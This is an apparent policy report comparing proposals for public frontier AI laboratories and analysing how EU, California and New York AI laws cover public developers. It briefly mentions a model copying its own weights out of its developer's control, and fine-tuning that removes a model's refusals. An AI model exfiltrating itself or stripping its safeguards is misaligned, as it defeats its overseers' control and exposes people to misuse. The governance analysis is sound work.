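A government hosting someone else's model can filter its answers and take it offline, but one that trains its own can also decide how capable to make it or whether to build it at all. Several proposals would give those decisions to a new international laboratory with safety rules in its founding documents.

Many proposals for public frontier laboratories use the label "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. An online post, *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, cites the Simon Institute's count of 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects under that name. Some would build frontier models, while others would test companies' models or add to Europe's computing power. Those that would build models differ mainly on what should happen to the companies already at the frontier.

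### A European laboratory that competes

Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed plan in *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations. Their laboratory would develop the science of "trustworthy general-purpose AI" and speed up useful applications. Its founders would be EU and other European Economic Area countries, plus the UK, Switzerland and Canada. They estimate it would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres.

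Suppose a team at this laboratory wants to train a model that finds flaws in software. Its work would go through four stages:

1. The prospective director of the programme spends three months refining the plan with independent experts, who recommend whether to approve it.
2. The laboratory's leaders approve the programme and assign it to a security tier. Lower-tier work can spread across universities and companies. A model that could help hackers would belong in the upper tier, where staff of the laboratory do nearly all the work, often in secure premises.
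3. Before the team scales the model up significantly, a Scaling and Deployment Board of outside experts gives its advice. The Member Representative Board, made up of politicians from the member countries, then decides.
4. The danger of the finished model determines its release. The laboratory publishes the weights of safer models, licenses the weights of riskier ones to qualified firms, and offers the most dangerous only as a service on its own computers.

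The third stage gives governments real power over the laboratory. Major decisions would need a supermajority, with votes weighted partly by each country's contribution, so a minority could block a risky project. But the blueprint does not define "significant" scaling, so the leaders might never refer a training run they considered routine to the politicians. It also does not name anyone who could halt a run already in progress.

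The tests have not yet been written. A Safety and Security Framework would set out which abilities call for which precautions. Petropoulos and colleagues give one example, in which a model that becomes good enough at synthetic biology triggers closer monitoring and stronger protection against theft, but they give no thresholds or pass marks. They would start from the voluntary frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind because no standard one existed, so the public laboratory would initially adapt its most important safety rules from those companies.

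The Scaling and Deployment Board would help write this framework, share responsibility for making staff follow it, and audit their compliance. It would therefore partly be auditing itself. A separate Mission Alignment Board would be better placed to audit compliance, since the blueprint already has it carry out internal audits and publish parts of them without interference from managers.

The release stages also include no option for a model too dangerous to offer even as a service. Petropoulos and colleagues think income from the hosted service might exceed the cost of the research programmes. The laboratory would then have a financial reason to sell access to a very dangerous model instead of withholding it, unless the unwritten framework forbade it.

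### A laboratory with no legal rivals

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose an international laboratory, MAGIC, and a ban on anyone else training advanced models. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that can match or outdo people at most kinds of work. They argue that testing finished models comes too late, since a system might become dangerous during training.

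The ban would apply to training runs above a compute threshold. Countries that signed the treaty would make cloud companies block larger runs, check one another's compliance, and restrict exports of AI chips to countries that stayed out. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ operations, which they expect to fall as developers learn to get more from less computing. Training Apertus took nearly seven times as many, so it would have been illegal, even though the model is probably too weak in science to add much severe risk. In a footnote, they also describe a milder version, with audits and reporting above a lower threshold and a ban only above a higher one.

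Researchers at MAGIC would first try to build "provably safe" models about as capable as existing ones, and only then slowly build more capable models. If they could not prove a model safe, they would stop building and wait for new evidence.

This is the strictest stopping rule of these proposals, because the builders have to show that continuing is safe. But Hausenloy and colleagues do not specify who would judge the proof or what it would consist of, and they acknowledge that safer designs have little empirical evidence behind them.

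The plans for MAGIC are more specific about security. Its sensitive computers would not be connected to the internet. Its scientists would work in separate groups, undergo background checks and have their private lives monitored, and they could go to prison for leaking secrets. MAGIC would also vet research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries. For example, its researchers might find a way to match a large model's ability with a much smaller one. The smaller model might be easier to understand and control, but outsiders could apply the method to their largest models and make them far more capable. They might also use it to build a powerful model without crossing the legal threshold.

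Member countries would share the benefits, starting with scientific results such as new medical treatments. A country could join the ban and receive these benefits without access to the most sensitive research. The proposal has no budget, voting rules or procedure for removing a director, and it does not address whether governments would agree to the ban. In *Taking control* (2023), which describes another version of MAGIC, development goes ahead once "world leaders and AI experts" have determined that it is safe. A treaty would have to specify which leaders would decide and what would happen if they disagreed.

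Merging existing projects would be another way to create a single laboratory. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage favours combining frontier efforts in one secure project. He notes that his definition leaves open the project's goals, which countries would take part, and whether it would start from scratch or build on existing companies.

### Airbus for AI and the new European laboratory

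*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries such as Canada, Germany and Japan jointly create a "Public AI Company". The precedent is Airbus, which European governments created in the 1970s by pooling money and expertise to compete with Boeing. National laboratories and firms would train large models together and sell access through a common service. A partner in each country would run the models there and adapt them to local languages.

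Tan and colleagues mention safety as one of several reasons to avoid concentrating power in a single country, not as a founding purpose of this company. Independent audits for misuse, bias and robustness appear only in an appendix on running the national partners as regulated utilities, which would be optional for each country. A small levy on revenue would pay for them.

The appendix also suggests that regulators could link the profits a utility earns on new infrastructure to "open-weights releases or independent audits". For severe risks, it is a mistake to let a utility choose between the two, because publishing a model's weights is no substitute for testing it first. A writer in the Taipei Times (2025) proposes a version that would give the base models away as free infrastructure. It would face less pressure to earn money but could not recall a faulty model.

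| | CERN for AI | MAGIC | Airbus for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | European countries and Canada, with partial members later | Any country that signs the treaty | Middle powers, starting with a few laboratories |
| Funding | €30–35 billion over three years, from governments, the EU and firms | Member countries; amount not specified | Public and private investment, then sales |
| Control of weights | Published, licensed or kept in-house, depending on danger | Kept in a secure facility; later use by members if safe | National partners own their adapted versions |
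| Security | Two tiers; detailed standards still to be written | Isolated computers, vetted staff, separate teams | Not specified |
| Tests before scaling or release | Required, but without thresholds | Proof of safety; method not specified | Audits, if a country chooses the utility model |
| Power to stop a project | Governments approve major scaling | Work stops without proof; judge not specified | Planned shutdown for commercial failure only |
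| Sharing of results | Open by default, with exceptions for security | Only after vetting | Through a common service |

European governments have begun to set up their own laboratory. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. It will combine public computing with private investment, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The laboratory will be a non-profit. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion, about a thirtieth of what Petropoulos and colleagues wanted, and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

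The governments say they want to rely less on American and Chinese providers. No published safety charter for EFAI has been found. If the founders have not yet decided who can stop a project, they have a few months to decide before the first researchers arrive.

In June, US officials were considering a public stake in AI, according to Euronews' *Public ownership of AI* (2026). Shares can give a government votes and some of the profits, but it would still have to negotiate with the company or pass a law to get models tested before release.

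### The same charter with and without rivals

A charter could forbid a laboratory to train a larger model until it has shown that its current one is safe. If an exclusive laboratory takes an extra year to show this, it delays all frontier development. People wait longer for new medicines and other benefits, but no rival can use the time to build something more dangerous.

If a public laboratory competes with companies, its safety rule delays only its own models. During a delay, its customers and engineers may leave, and the companies keep improving their models. Its leaders would also have a tempting argument for relaxing the rule, because by the end of the year their unreleased model might be less capable than one already on sale.

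As a hypothetical example, suppose five companies each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a severe accident over some period, and the charter limits the public laboratory's chance to 2 per cent. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident is one minus the chance that they all avoid one.

| Situation | Calculation | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Five companies | 1 − 0.9⁵ | 41.0% |
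| Five companies and the public laboratory | 1 − 0.9⁵ × 0.98 | 42.1% |
| The same, with each company's risk cut to 8% | 1 − 0.92⁵ × 0.98 | 35.4% |
| The same, with each company's risk raised to 11% | 1 − 0.89⁵ × 0.98 | 45.3% |
| The public laboratory alone, under a ban that works | 1 − 0.98 | 2.0% |
| The same, plus one secret project with a 30% risk | 1 − 0.98 × 0.7 | 31.4% |

Adding a very careful competing laboratory slightly increases the total risk if nothing else changes, because an accident could happen there too. In the example, the laboratory would only have to cut each company's risk from 10 to about 9.6 per cent to offset this. But if its arrival made the companies hurry, their risk could rise by at least as much.

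For a competing laboratory, the rules on sharing safety research matter at least as much as the rules for its own models. It should quickly publish methods that companies can use, but many of these methods also make models more capable. Petropoulos and colleagues propose sharing research by default and withholding sensitive work. This seems the right approach for a laboratory that would reduce risk mainly by making other developers' models safer.

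An exclusive laboratory depends far more on enforcement. A single secret project accounts for nearly all the risk in the last row of the table, and people who would defy an international ban are unlikely to be especially careful. Theft is also more serious, because stolen weights would give the thief abilities that nobody could legally get elsewhere. This makes MAGIC's harsh security rules easier to understand. The same rules would do less good at a competing laboratory if similar models were already on sale.

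### How far the CERN comparison holds

CERN's founding convention, signed in 1953, limits the organisation to fundamental research. CERN must have "no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Edoardo Amaldi, one of the physicists who founded it, wanted to keep out secret and military work. In *All sounds good except when you look*, Seifert brings this part of CERN's history into the debate about AI.

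CERN is good evidence that countries can pay for an expensive machine together and share it for decades. In Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, an advocate calls CERN a "proven blueprint" for ambitious scientific collaboration and argues that the Commission's AI plans fall well short of it. Petropoulos and colleagues also want to copy CERN's funding model, under which members commit for at least seven years.

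CERN's example is much weaker evidence about safety, because the proposed AI laboratories could not follow its rule on openness. People cannot do much harm by knowing about the Higgs boson, the particle that CERN's physicists discovered in 2012. But a thief who copies an AI model's weights can run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train. Both *Building CERN for AI* and MAGIC therefore provide for secret work, and the European plan includes cybersecurity research that armies would find useful.

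Secrecy also takes away one of CERN's safeguards, which is that physicists around the world can read its results and find its mistakes. A closed laboratory needs inspectors with the clearance to see everything and the freedom to report what they find. Petropoulos and colleagues partly provide for this with independent boards, protection for whistleblowers, and public safety assessments. Hausenloy and colleagues give much more detail on how MAGIC would keep outsiders out than on how anyone would check the people inside.

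They also compare MAGIC's monopoly with CERN's control of the Large Hadron Collider. But CERN has no legal monopoly. Other countries are free to build a bigger collider, though most are unwilling to pay for one. Many companies and governments can afford to train advanced AI models and expect to profit from them, so MAGIC would need a law to stop them.

Some people feared that CERN's collider would create dangerous black holes. Its physicists could answer that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. An AI laboratory has no comparable natural record to consult before it trains a new model, so its charter has to specify tests.

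### Objections and replies

Pataki and Reddel, in *EU needs a CERN moment*, concede that the cost of €30 billion to €35 billion is significant, but argue that without big improvements in AI, Europe could miss the next technology boom as it missed the last. This is a reason to spend money on AI, but it doesn't show that the amount is enough. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who also wants allied democracies to build frontier models, estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years, according to Tom Reed. That is roughly ten times as much per year. Leicht's *The Moonshot* adds that even companies close to the frontier are struggling, and that xAI now rents computing to Anthropic.

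*Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) is more optimistic. It estimates that European and other allied countries could probably produce frontier models within a few years if they pooled their computing, though keeping up would probably take much more investment. It also reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who have left their home countries, so a laboratory would have to persuade many of them to move back.

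Tan and colleagues want to keep the initial cost low. They think ten people could build a first product in three months, using existing open models and 100,000 chip-hours of computing, which would cost about $150,000. The main training run of the larger Apertus model used sixty times as many chip-hours. The product might show whether people want the service, but not whether a charter can control a frontier laboratory.

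The post that calls a CERN for AI a distraction argues that a new public laboratory would stay two or three generations behind the leading AI companies unless governments paused frontier development. If so, the laboratory could not use its own models to study the most dangerous abilities.

Petropoulos and colleagues reply that their laboratory need not reach the frontier immediately. They would set it up as an EU joint undertaking, the same legal form as EuroHPC JU, the body behind the gigafactories. EuroHPC JU was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it, but it had only 36 staff by the end of 2023, and the new laboratory would need scientists whom companies pay very well. Petropoulos and colleagues attribute EuroHPC JU's administrative problems to unclear governance, so they would specify in their laboratory's rules who is responsible for hiring. They would also offer competitive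 salaries and avoid the restrictive hiring conditions that EuroHPC JU chose for itself.

Europe may also build the institution piece by piece. The Centre for Future Generations has since suggested that RAISE, an EU programme for AI in science, could become the research hub of its proposed laboratory.

Hausenloy and colleagues avoid the problem by proposing a ban on rival laboratories. Their laboratory would not need to work quickly as long as the ban held.

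**Concentration of power.** This objection is most serious for MAGIC, which would control the only advanced models in the world. Its proposers reply that every country could join and share the benefits. But if the leading members broke their promises, the other countries would have no advanced model of their own and no legal right to build one. Hausenloy and colleagues also consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. Researchers in different countries could then check one another's work, though more sites would be harder to guard.

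The European laboratory could not monopolise AI, but the countries that paid most might still dominate the laboratory. Petropoulos and colleagues would confine politicians to major strategic decisions and leave daily ones to the laboratory's leaders. They also want firm rules for suspending or expelling members that misbehave. Tan and colleagues would divide the work among national partners so that no single country runs the whole company.

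Petropoulos and colleagues want their laboratory to strengthen Europe's economy "from day one" and eventually to push the frontier responsibly. When these aims conflict, politicians will probably notice a late product more readily than a skipped safety test. Their proposal's main protection against this is to reserve at least a quarter of the laboratory's computing and staff spending for foundational research. If the same share applied to the whole budget, it would be at least €7.5 billion.

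Foundational research includes making models reason more reliably and invent fewer facts. This work is useful, but companies want it too, and the laboratory could spend the entire reserved quarter on it without studying weapons or loss of control. A reserve limited to tests of dangerous abilities would be harder to divert.

Hausenloy and colleagues answer the same objection by making safety MAGIC's main task and removing its competitors. Its members could still put pressure on it, since they would join partly for medical breakthroughs and economic growth. After several years without a model that passed, they might decide that "provably safe" was too strict a standard. The treaty could make this harder by giving the judgment to a body that did not share in the benefits, and by requiring a public vote before anyone changed the standard.

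## Whether AI safety laws written for companies bind public developers

A public laboratory without a safety charter may still have duties under general AI law. The most relevant laws for the European and American projects are the EU's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators wrote the rules on advanced models in these laws mainly for companies. The AI Act expressly covers public authorities that release models, the RAISE Act excludes most public developers, and it is unclear whether California's law covers them. In all three laws, the main duties on severe risk apply only to models trained with more computing power than Apertus was.

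### Who counts as a developer

The AI Act places its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform many kinds of task. A provider can be a "public authority, agency or other body" as well as a company. It must have developed the model, or had someone else develop it, and placed it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies these terms. Posting weights in a public online repository counts as placing a model on the market. Some internal use also counts, if it affects people's rights. A benefits agency that trained a general-purpose model to help decide claims would therefore have a provider's duties even if it never released the model. When a consortium builds a model, the provider is usually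 the coordinator, but it can also be the consortium itself. The act also covers providers outside the EU, such as the Swiss universities behind Apertus.

It is unclear whether the act covers universities, mainly because it defines supplying a model as something done "in the course of a commercial activity". The definition includes free supply, so a university that gives its model away could still be covered. The Commission refers to the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, under which a non-profit can carry out a commercial activity if it supplies a product in a business context. A team that regularly publishes new versions, works with a telecoms company and lets businesses use its model would have trouble arguing that its activity is not commercial.

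A footnote in the guidelines gives universities some support for arguing that the act does not cover their models. When the Commission was setting a threshold, it used several models from academic groups and non-profits as examples, then dropped them as unrepresentative of what the act should cover. But those groups had trained their models only for research. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

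Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before release. A university could train and study a very capable model in its own laboratory without taking on a provider's duties. It would probably lose the exemption once it published the weights for general use.

Senate Bill 53 applies to a "frontier developer", defined as a "person" who has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The text in *California SB 53* (2025), from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, does not define "person". The vetoed SB 1047 defined the term, and the definition ended with "any other nongovernmental organization", which suggested that public bodies were exempt. One could argue that legislators left those words out of SB 53 to widen the law.

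However, California courts have traditionally presumed that general words in a statute do not include government agencies. In *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), the state's Supreme Court held that school districts were not "persons" under the state's false claims law, but that charter schools run by outside organisations were. On that reasoning, the University of California might well be exempt from Senate Bill 53, while a separate non-profit that trained a public model would probably have to comply. So would a private university such as Stanford, because the bill does not exempt academic research.

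New York's law is clearer than California's about whom it covers. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). She had objected that the original bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), and the amendments brought it closer to California's law. The amended text (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) uses California's 10²⁶ threshold, but its definition of "person" includes the wording about nongovernmental organisations that California dropped.

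The act also contains two express exemptions. One covers accredited colleges and universities in New York to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. It would not cover a chatbot that a private university in Manhattan sold to the public, or research at a university in Massachusetts. The other covers Empire AI, the state's shared computing consortium, whatever it does, so Empire AI could train a commercial model above the threshold and have no duties under the act.

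**National security.** The AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Both state laws exclude lawful federal government activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, and states generally have little power to regulate federal operations. Senate Bill 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, which could matter for national laboratories that universities run for the Energy Department. The classified government facility that Sitaraman and Pascal want for dangerous AI systems would therefore probably fall outside all three laws. Any outside check on it would have to come from Congress or the law that created it.

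### What a covered developer must do

Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation for regulators, including test results
- give information to businesses that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content.

The first two duties do not apply to an open model unless it is powerful enough to count as a "systemic risk" under the act. A model qualifies as open only if its developer publishes the weights and information about the model's design and use, and lets anyone use, alter and pass on the model without paying. TNO charges for GPT-NL's weights, so GPT-NL does not qualify. Apertus probably qualifies because its licence is permissive. An open model's licence can still place proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, so some of the conditions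 in licences like Lithuania's may be allowed.

The developer of an open model below the systemic-risk threshold can therefore comply with the act's rules for general-purpose models without testing whether the model helps with weapons. The developer's two remaining duties concern copyright and training data.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines that hold it. These duties apply even if the provider releases the weights. The provider can contest the classification by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced, but the European Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to take a model out of the category.

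Both state laws have two levels of duty. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, covering details such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue including their affiliates, must publish and follow a detailed plan for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part.

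The revenue test suits public bodies poorly. The University of California takes in tens of billions of dollars a year, partly through its hospitals, so if it counted as a "person", it would be a large developer even with a small AI team. A new non-profit laboratory might spend a billion dollars of public money on a model and earn very little, and neither law specifies whether grants count as revenue. New York's legislature had originally set the test at more than $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). That test would have suited a grant-funded laboratory much better because it measured spending on the models themselves.

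| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public authority as developer | Covered if it places a model on the market | Unclear | Probably not covered |
| University | Covered, except for work solely for research | Private: covered. Public: unclear | Exempt for academic research if in New York |
| Computing threshold for severe-risk duties | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
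| Revenue test for the fullest duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Main enforcer | European Commission | Attorney General | Attorney General and a state financial regulator |

The EU amended its AI Act in 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation gives organisations more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk systems, such as some that governments use to decide on benefits. It does not delay the duties for general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* points out. Those duties began on 2 August 2025, a month before the first release of Apertus. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

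The amendments also prohibit AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems designed to make such material, and systems that could foreseeably produce it if their providers have not taken reasonable precautions. A public body that offered an image generator would need safeguards against this even if it had trained the model with very little computing power. When regulators judge what a provider should do about reported misuse, the amendments allow them to consider how it distributes its system, including open release.

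### The computer's owner

None of the three laws makes a computing centre responsible for a model merely because somebody trained it there. Under the AI Act, the team that develops and releases the model is the provider. Under the state laws, the developer is whoever trained the model or started the training.

The owner of a supercomputer takes on duties under the act if it also develops a model or an AI system. ETH Zurich, which runs CSCS, may be a provider because it helped to build Apertus, but not because it owns the supercomputer. A computing centre that builds a public chatbot on someone else's model becomes the provider of an AI system, for which the act has separate rules.

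The AI Act requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to protect the model's "physical infrastructure", which may belong to someone else. The provider would then need a contract with the owner covering locks, staff access and network monitoring. The contract should also require the owner to report break-ins promptly, since the owner would often notice them first.

The laws differ on when a security breach must be reported. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, counts serious breaches as reportable incidents, including the theft of a model's weights, as well as cases in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's control. In California and New York, stolen weights are a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury, so a public laboratory could have a model stolen and not have to report it to either state until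 someone was hurt.

### How much computing crosses the thresholds

Before a large training run, a provider must estimate the total computing power it will use. For large language models, the Commission's guidelines accept the usual formula of six operations per parameter per training token. For the larger Apertus model, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, it gives

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

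That is a little under two-thirds of the EU threshold. The team's own estimate was 6.74 × 10²⁴, which is about 7 per cent higher and well within the 30 per cent error the Commission allows.

The Commission treats later training by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the operations used in that training count toward the model's total. If the team's estimate is right, about 7.8 trillion more tokens of training would put the same 70-billion-parameter model over the threshold. The developers would then have to evaluate its systemic risks, even if they regarded the result as a routine update.

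A provider can also estimate computing power from its hardware:

C = N × L × H × U.

C is the number of operations, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H a chip's maximum operations per second, and U the share of that maximum it achieves in practice. For a chip such as Nvidia's H100, H is about 10¹⁵. If U is 40 per cent, each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, and 100,000 chips do 4 × 10¹⁹.

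| Amount of computing | Operations | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's usual minimum for a general-purpose model | 10²³ | 42 minutes |
| An allocation of 100,000 chip-hours | 1.4 × 10²³ | 1 hour |
| Apertus 70B, by the formula | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 44 hours |
| Presumption of systemic risk in the EU | 10²⁵ | 2.9 days |
| Frontier model in California and New York | 10²⁶ | 29 days |

A large EU gigafactory is to reach at least this size after expansion, so a customer that used the whole site would cross the EU threshold in about three days. Almost any serious attempt to build a frontier model there for release in Europe would trigger the systemic-risk duties.

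The customer would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that its model would cross the threshold. Because developers plan their computing in advance, the notice may be due before or soon after training starts. The Commission would therefore hear about the largest projects early, which partly makes up for the weak reporting terms in the gigafactory tender. But it would still depend on the customer's honesty, because the site's operator has no duty to report a very large training run.

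### Small allocations and strong open models

Thresholds based on computing power work best for models that a developer trains from scratch. Training compute is easy to calculate, and a developer can usually tell in advance whether it will cross a threshold. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. This proxy is weakest for the users public computing centres mostly serve, who often start from a model that somebody else has trained.

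Suppose the chemist from the NAIRR example downloads an open model with 300 billion parameters that its developer trained on 20 trillion tokens. The original training took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The chemist fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of chemistry, which takes

6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × 10⁸ = 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations.

On the same assumptions about speed, that is 125 chip-hours, so an allocation of 100,000 chip-hours would cover 800 such runs. Yet one such run might be enough to make the model much better at designing toxic molecules, or to remove its refusals.

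Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Here that threshold is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, more than 66,000 times what the chemist used. The whole allocation would be little more than 1 per cent of the threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test.

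AI Singapore is probably in a similar position with the models it adapts from Alibaba's Qwen. Unless its additional training takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model, it will generally not count as the provider of the adapted version, even if that training makes the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

The Commission has some room to act in unusual cases. The one-third figure is only an indication, and the test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could argue that a small but very dangerous change meets it. It can also designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the act's scientific panel. It can use either power only if somebody notices the model first. A tool that only suggested molecules might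 not count as general-purpose.

The guidelines justify the one-third test, which exempts small modifiers, partly on the ground that the original provider cannot be expected to foresee the effects of very large changes. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. A careful provider of an open model above the threshold would therefore test fine-tuned copies, including some with refusals removed, before publishing the weights. This division of work is sensible because one developer can test on behalf of thousands of later users. But it fails if the original model was below 10²⁵, because its provider has no duty to assess systemic risk.

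The more natural reading of the two state laws is that the chemist has no duties under either. They define a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold, and the chemist used only a tiny fraction of that amount. If the original model had taken 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the chemist's version would apparently still be a frontier model, because the laws count fine-tuning together with the original training.

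Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, creates another gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer does not have to count the computing power that went into the larger model. A public team with a modest computing allocation could therefore produce a model considerably more capable than its counted computing power suggests.

Lowering the thresholds would catch more of these cases but also impose paperwork on thousands of harmless projects. Adding questions about misuse to applications for computing time, as suggested earlier for NAIRR, would be more selective.

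### Who could enforce the law against a public body

The European Commission alone enforces the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models itself, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A public laboratory with almost no turnover could therefore be fined up to €15 million, which is more than GPT-NL's entire public budget.

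The Commission may have to supervise its own partners. If the European Future AI Initiative, which the Commission helped to launch, uses more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, the Commission's AI Office will have to decide whether the model is safe enough. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. It would be wise to do so for any model it has helped to fund.

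Enforcement would be harder against a public developer outside the EU. Non-EU providers normally have to appoint a representative in the EU, but those with open models below the systemic-risk threshold do not. If the Swiss team neglected its copyright policy, the Commission could write to the developers in Zurich and Lausanne and order the model off the EU market, but downloaded copies would remain in use.

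The AI Office generally also supervises an AI system, such as a chatbot, if the same organisation provides both the system and the model it is built on. The 2026 amendments extend this to organisations that belong to the same undertaking, according to the European Parliament. National authorities supervise most other systems. Under Article 99 of the act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined, so a city in one country might be fined for a breach that would bring no fine in another. The European Data Protection Supervisor can fine EU institutions and agencies, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 100* sets out.

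In California, the civil penalties in Senate Bill 53 apply only to large frontier developers. A small public laboratory above the computing threshold would have to report a critical safety incident, but would face no penalty under the bill for failing to do so. The bill also forbids every frontier developer, large or small, to retaliate against safety staff who disclose a serious danger. Those employees can sue, so this may be the most enforceable part of the law for a small laboratory.

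New York likewise limits its main penalties to large developers, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive incident reports and can write further rules. It can also charge a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a required statement about its ownership and contacts. The office cannot write rules that extend the law to Empire AI, because the exemption is in the statute.

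California's legislators could remove most of the uncertainty by adding one sentence stating that "person" includes public agencies and universities. They will have an occasion to do so from 1 January 2027, when the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the bill's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, taking account of advice from academics and government bodies. The department could also suggest a spending test for laboratories funded by grants.

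The AI Act already allows public developers in Europe to sign the safety commitments in the EU's code of practice, even if their models fall below the systemic-risk threshold. The code sets out detailed measures for the most powerful models. Breaking a commitment that the act did not require would probably not lead to a fine. But a funder could make signing a condition of a grant and cut off the project's computing time if the developer failed to do the tests it had committed to.
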